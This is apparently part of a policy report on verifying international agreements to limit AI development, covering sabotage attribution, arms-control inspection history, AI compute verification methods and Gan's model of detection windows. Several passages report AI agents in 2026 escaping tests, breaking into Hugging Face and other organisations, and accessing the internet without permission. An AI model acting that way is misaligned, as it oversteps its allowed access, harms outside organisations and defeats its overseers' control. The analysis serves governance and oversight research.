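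Frequent accidents would make it hard to tell whether a failure was caused by sabotage. Suppose one training run in five fails by itself, and a rival ruins one in twenty. When a run fails, the chance that the rival was responsible is about 21 per cent, so a government that retaliated every time would be wrong in about four cases out of five. If only one run in fifty failed by itself, the chance would be about 72 per cent. More reliable engineering would therefore make sabotage easier to recognise, while a hurried programme with many failures would give its government more occasions to suspect an attack.

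An attacker could also claim that its AI had escaped from a test. Since AI systems did break into other organisations during tests in 2026, the victim could not easily dismiss the excuse. Accepting it would allow the attacker to use it again, but retaliating might punish a real accident. A government could use an incident channel to say that an escaped system was its own, but it would need to support this with evidence such as test records, which might reveal how advanced its programme was.

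MAIM makes it more dangerous for a government to admit that it has lost control of an AI. The admission would confirm that its programme threatens other countries, which is one of the grounds for sabotage. The government might therefore say nothing and hope to recapture the system. If the system then appeared in a rival's military network, the government's silence would make the accident look much more like an attack.

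## Can a ban on development be checked in time?

A government that could inspect a rival's AI programme could tell whether a system had escaped by accident or been released as an attack, and whether the rival was keeping a promise to avoid dangerous work. But few governments allow rivals to inspect them that closely, and inspectors who are let in may find the banned work only after it has caused an accident.

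### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less and settling their disputes on the same terms, yet the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its economic output on armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but that those inspectors would also see things that could help their own country win a war.

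They set out the argument in a mathematical model of two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming too or by attacking. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- Inspectors must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat that cheating doesn't pay. This sets a minimum level of openness.
- Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the agreement. This sets a maximum.

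If one state needs more inspection than the other will allow, the two cannot agree on a ban, however much both would save. If a state can learn enough from its own satellites and spies, it doesn't need inspectors, and the other state's limit on inspection no longer matters.

Large warships were easy to watch between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited such ships without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections, partly because it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee, to find out that British stocks of war material had run dangerously low.

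Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors who searched the office and Saddam's palaces thoroughly would also have learned how to get past his guards. American officials thought the obstruction meant Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

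Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have settled the question, as an American-led survey team did after the invasion. But that team worked in a country whose government had already fallen, so its success is weak evidence of what a government in power would accept. Their broader claim is more persuasive. The arms races they examine, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The same difficulty came up in each, though it may not always have been the main obstacle.

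### Telling military work from civilian work

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they learn in the process, depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military work from civilian work and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If military and civilian work look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will come across many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

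| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military work is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles in silos, which satellites can count | Large warships, which spies and newspapers could follow from outside |
| Military work is hard to recognise | Nuclear material, where inspectors must go inside but learn little about other forces | Biotechnology, where inspectors must see a great deal and may learn valuable trade secrets |

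Governments have found workable ways to check agreements in the first three cases, but rarely in the fourth. The United States and the Soviet Union tried several times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. They failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. American officials were also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine American satellites, which by then supported most of the U.S. armed forces.

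AI software resembles biotechnology in that the same model can do civilian and military work, and many industries use it. Daley puts the computers that train the largest models between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips because it is large, needs power and cooling, and depends on a fragile supply chain. But the same cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency.

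### What accident risk adds

Most arms inspectors count and measure things. Baker describes how inspectors under the American and Soviet missile treaties signed from 1987 onwards mainly counted missiles and checked their length. To prevent a development accident, inspectors would also have to judge how carefully people were working.

An inspector at Bikini in 1954 could have counted the bombs correctly and still missed the designers' mistake about Castle Bravo's fuel. To prevent the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, an inspector would have had to notice a missing filter within hours. In 2026 OpenAI's own staff missed what the company's AI agents were doing, so an outside inspector would have needed to understand the test system better than its operators did.

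To judge safety, inspectors need designs, test results and a good knowledge of how the staff work, which are among the things a weapons laboratory most wants to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, accident risk raises the minimum openness needed to check compliance without raising the maximum a government will accept. But the inspected government doesn't want an accident either, so it has less reason to deceive a safety inspector than an inspector looking for hidden missiles. It may still refuse access, because a record of what went wrong in a test also shows how far the programme has got.

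Governments that ban an activity completely do not have to judge whether it is safe, because inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is doing it. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy and the ABM Treaty's limit on field tests both used this idea. But the limit has to come before the dangerous step, and inspectors have to find a violation before anyone takes that step.

Older arms control agreements often left plenty of time to respond to a violation. A navy that learned late about a rival's battleship could still start building its own. The stations that monitor nuclear tests, by contrast, detect an explosion only after it has happened. The risk of exposure may deter a government, but detection cannot undo the fallout. Daley makes a similar point about AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have learned of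 it too late to give any warning.

Late detection also weakens Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that two rivals could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming. They find that this holds even for a weapon that one state could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect inspection, the slower state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have done without an agreement. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is the finished weapon, but arming in response does nothing to contain an escaped germ or AI system.

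### Fifty years of nuclear inspections

The IAEA has the longest experience of checking dual-use work inside countries. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors measure the material, compare buildings with their plans and install cameras. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these checks.

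The agency did much worse at finding sites that states had not declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that it failed to notice. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War of 1991. The original agreements left this gap partly because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites and because governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

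After the discovery in Iraq, the agency negotiated stronger agreements called Additional Protocols. These let inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings. Only Iran seems to have pursued a weapon while applying such an agreement, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there. This single case is weak evidence of how well the agreements work. The agency is also slow to establish that a state has no undeclared material or activities. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

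This record is worrying because a hidden laboratory may well be more prone to accidents than a declared one. Its managers can't easily consult outside safety experts, and they may rush to finish before anyone finds them.

Baker was nevertheless cautiously hopeful about AI. With enough preparation, checking very large training runs would be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. For example, inspectors under the New START treaty counted the warheads on American and Russian missiles through soft covers that hid the design. Rough estimates suggested that inspecting data centres would cost no more than inspecting nuclear sites. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew from weaker ones, so Baker recommended starting early with a limited system that governments could extend.

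"Managed" here means that governments adopted a system and it has had no known major failure. Nearly all experience with such systems comes from counting and measuring. One of Baker's examples of a possible AI rule is that developers would have to stop training a model once it became good enough at hacking. Applying that rule would instead require testing how well the model could hack, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026 happened during such tests.

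### Five ways to check on AI

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. The agreement would make surprises less likely but would not limit what either country could build. A joint technical office would compare the declarations with other evidence, which could include chip inventories, declared data centres, training records, visits and data from the chips themselves. The warning channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 includes none of these.

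A chip inventory would record how many advanced chips each country had and follow them from the factory to the data centre. It would be practical partly because the industry that makes these chips is highly concentrated. Baker suggests adapting the accounts that states keep of nuclear material, with separate checks for chips that disappear on the way, are kept at hidden sites or have been altered. So far this is only a proposal. Even the American export controls don't show where every chip is, because some are smuggled. A complete inventory would also reveal how much computing power a country could mobilise in an emergency and where a shortage would hurt it most.

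Large data centres are the easiest thing to check in 2026. The buildings and their power supplies are visible from outside, and governments can check them using satellite pictures. Governments lack a formal declaration of sites from each country, which would make any undeclared large site suspicious. Neither a picture nor a declaration shows what the computers are doing. Declaring locations could also give rivals a list of targets, which matters more if they are threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar danger when they told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

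Training records would show what the computers had done. Companies already keep detailed records, but these are not always reliable, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Daley's joint office would receive regular, narrow reports based on logs that show whether anyone has altered them. Even a short report could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a full log how it trains its models.

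On-site access exists only where a company invites someone in. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither has offered this to inspectors from a rival government. Daley proposes "managed access", in which inspectors could request a visit with agreed limits if other evidence looked suspicious. Of the five methods, visits are the best way to judge how carefully people work. They would also expose the most secret information, including any military projects on the same computers.

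The last method is hardware attestation. Manufacturers would build chips that produce reports of how they have been used, signed cryptographically so that they are very hard to forge. The report might include a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could then prove that a training run had stayed below the limit while keeping its methods secret. In 2023 Baker thought this might be feasible but needed much more research. By August 2026, according to Daley, researchers had shown how to measure and reduce the leakage of secrets in six narrowly defined checking tasks. It is still unknown whether any such system could withstand a determined state.

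Most of these methods measure computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build a more capable model without exceeding the limit on computation. A finished model can also do more if it spends longer on each question. And a company could report every chip and training run correctly while its agents accessed the internet without permission, as OpenAI's did.

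### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Satellites, sensors and automatic analysis might make inspection more effective and less intrusive, but Daley argues that they can also make it more intrusive, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, a series of brief reports, combined with electricity use, job advertisements and satellite pictures, might show when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data that a rival has stored.

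A state that fears spying may hand over less data. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard of verification, as opponents of a complete nuclear test ban did in the 1960s. Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for an agreement.

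Better analysis lets inspectors learn more from the same data. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, this lowers both the minimum level of openness an agreement needs and the maximum that is safe. It makes an agreement harder only if the maximum falls faster than the minimum, which Daley shows is possible but not inevitable.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an example of the opposite result. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but American officials later decided that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories. By 1987 they had a narrower method, a sensor outside a missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a forbidden type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman consider this one of the changes that made the treaty possible.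 With a general system for analysing data, inspectors might learn things that the parties had not agreed to disclose.

Daley wants AI inspections to work more like the sensor. The inspected country should be able to check what data the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Specialists should try to defeat the system and publish how uncertain the results are. Both countries should start testing the methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. None of this would stop intelligence agencies from combining the inspectors' findings with their own.

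A neutral inspector could also help by telling each side only whether the other was complying. The IAEA works somewhat like this, and Baker quotes an agency report that mentions no confirmed leak of the confidential information the agency holds. But both rivals would have to trust the inspector, and safety is hard to reduce to a yes or no. An instrument may be able to show whether a training run exceeded a limit, but the inspector would have to judge whether a laboratory is careful enough, and the laboratory would have to show the evidence for that judgement.

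### Plan A and the shrinking window

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* is the most detailed attempt to calculate how much monitoring an AI agreement needs. It is also the source of the example payoffs used earlier for racing and pausing. Gan presents it as a test for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent.

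In Gan's example, one country is six months ahead when both pause. If the other secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it has made most of its progress by learning what the leader had already worked out, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the response window, the time in which the leader can detect the secret work and restart its own programme.

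Inspectors don't find a breakout at a fixed moment. If m is the average number of findings they would make per month while a country was cheating, and w is the window in months, then

chance of finding a breakout in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

A country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other country does and restarts development. Cheating no longer has the higher expected value once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. If there are 12 months in which to detect cheating, this requires a detection rate of 0.032 a month, or one detection every 31 months on average.

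Each country must also still prefer a pause to a race after paying for the monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month. A country will therefore pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. This is more than enough at the start of the pause.

The difficulty is that both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The leader is still just as far ahead, but it has less time to respond:

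| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Within the limit of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

After month 18.9, no amount of monitoring that both countries would pay for is enough, because the window is too short. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until at least month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart its programme or computing power doubled every three months.

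Agreements are harder between countries that are closer in capability. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were level, a secret programme would put one ahead immediately, and an agreement could work only if a small lead did not matter.

Gan emphasises that all the inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows how much compute a finding would really take. The exact months therefore mean little, but the window would shrink under any values as long as both countries kept adding chips. The example's pause is also shorter than Plan A's, at three years instead of five, and begins earlier, when AI can do machine learning engineering but does not yet match the best human scientists.

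Two other assumptions affect the result in opposite directions. Gan assumes that a country loses its position once the cheat overtakes it. But in the same example, a leader that noticed nothing for three years and then restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that goal mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. Gan also assumes that monitoring has no drawback except the resources it uses. If inspections also expose military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue, governments will accept less monitoring than the example allows.

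### What deterrence leaves open

At the start of the pause, monitoring just strong enough to deter a breakout would detect one in time in only 32 per cent of cases, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed in the other 68 per cent. Such monitoring can still deter, because cheating only has to leave a country no better off on average. But deterrence could fail if a government valued winning more than its rival supposed, or if a company ran a secret project without its government's knowledge.

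If a breakout could cause a catastrophe, 68 per cent is far too high. Gan gives a formula for holding it to any lower level:

findings needed per month = ln(1 ÷ tolerated chance of success) ÷ w

To limit a breakout's chance of success to 5 per cent with a 12-month window, inspectors would need ln(20) ÷ 12, or 0.25 findings a month. That rate is about 4.5 times the most that the two countries would pay for, and it would cost each of them 6.7, while the pause is worth only 2.5. At the highest rate they would pay for, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. The price of monitoring would have to fall by more than three-quarters before they would pay for the 5 per cent standard, and the window would already be shrinking by then.

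These figures still allow inspectors the full 12 months. That is the right deadline if the danger is that the cheat gets ahead, but an accident could happen much sooner. If a secret programme ran its first dangerous test after three months, monitoring at the deterrence level would find the programme before the test only 9 per cent of the time. Raising this to 95 per cent would take one finding a month, 18 times what the countries would pay for. Gan's calculation also places any disaster at the end of the period. An earlier disaster would make cheating harder to deter, because the cheat would lose less from a late discovery.

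In Gan's model, detecting that one country has broken the ban does not end the danger. The other country can respond only by restarting its own programme, and the first keeps going. This restores the balance between them but raises the chance of disaster from 20 per cent with one country racing to 40 per cent with two.

If the danger is great enough, the leader's threat to restart development if the follower cheats stops being believable. Gan repeats the calculation with the much higher risks from the paper's simulation, in which a race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. A race would become safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research during the pause. The agreement could then last from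 month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost at once.

When the danger is an accident, the response to a violation should stop the work rather than prompt the other country to start a second dangerous programme. Daley proposes checks that continue while a model is in training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other country's market. These penalties would take time to work, and a government close to a decisive lead might ignore them.

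Gan suggests that the two countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. This would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both. In the example, it would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Inspectors could probably measure how much computing power each laboratory gave to safety research. But a laboratory could give the promised amount and still leave a test system connected to the internet by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's tests in 2026.
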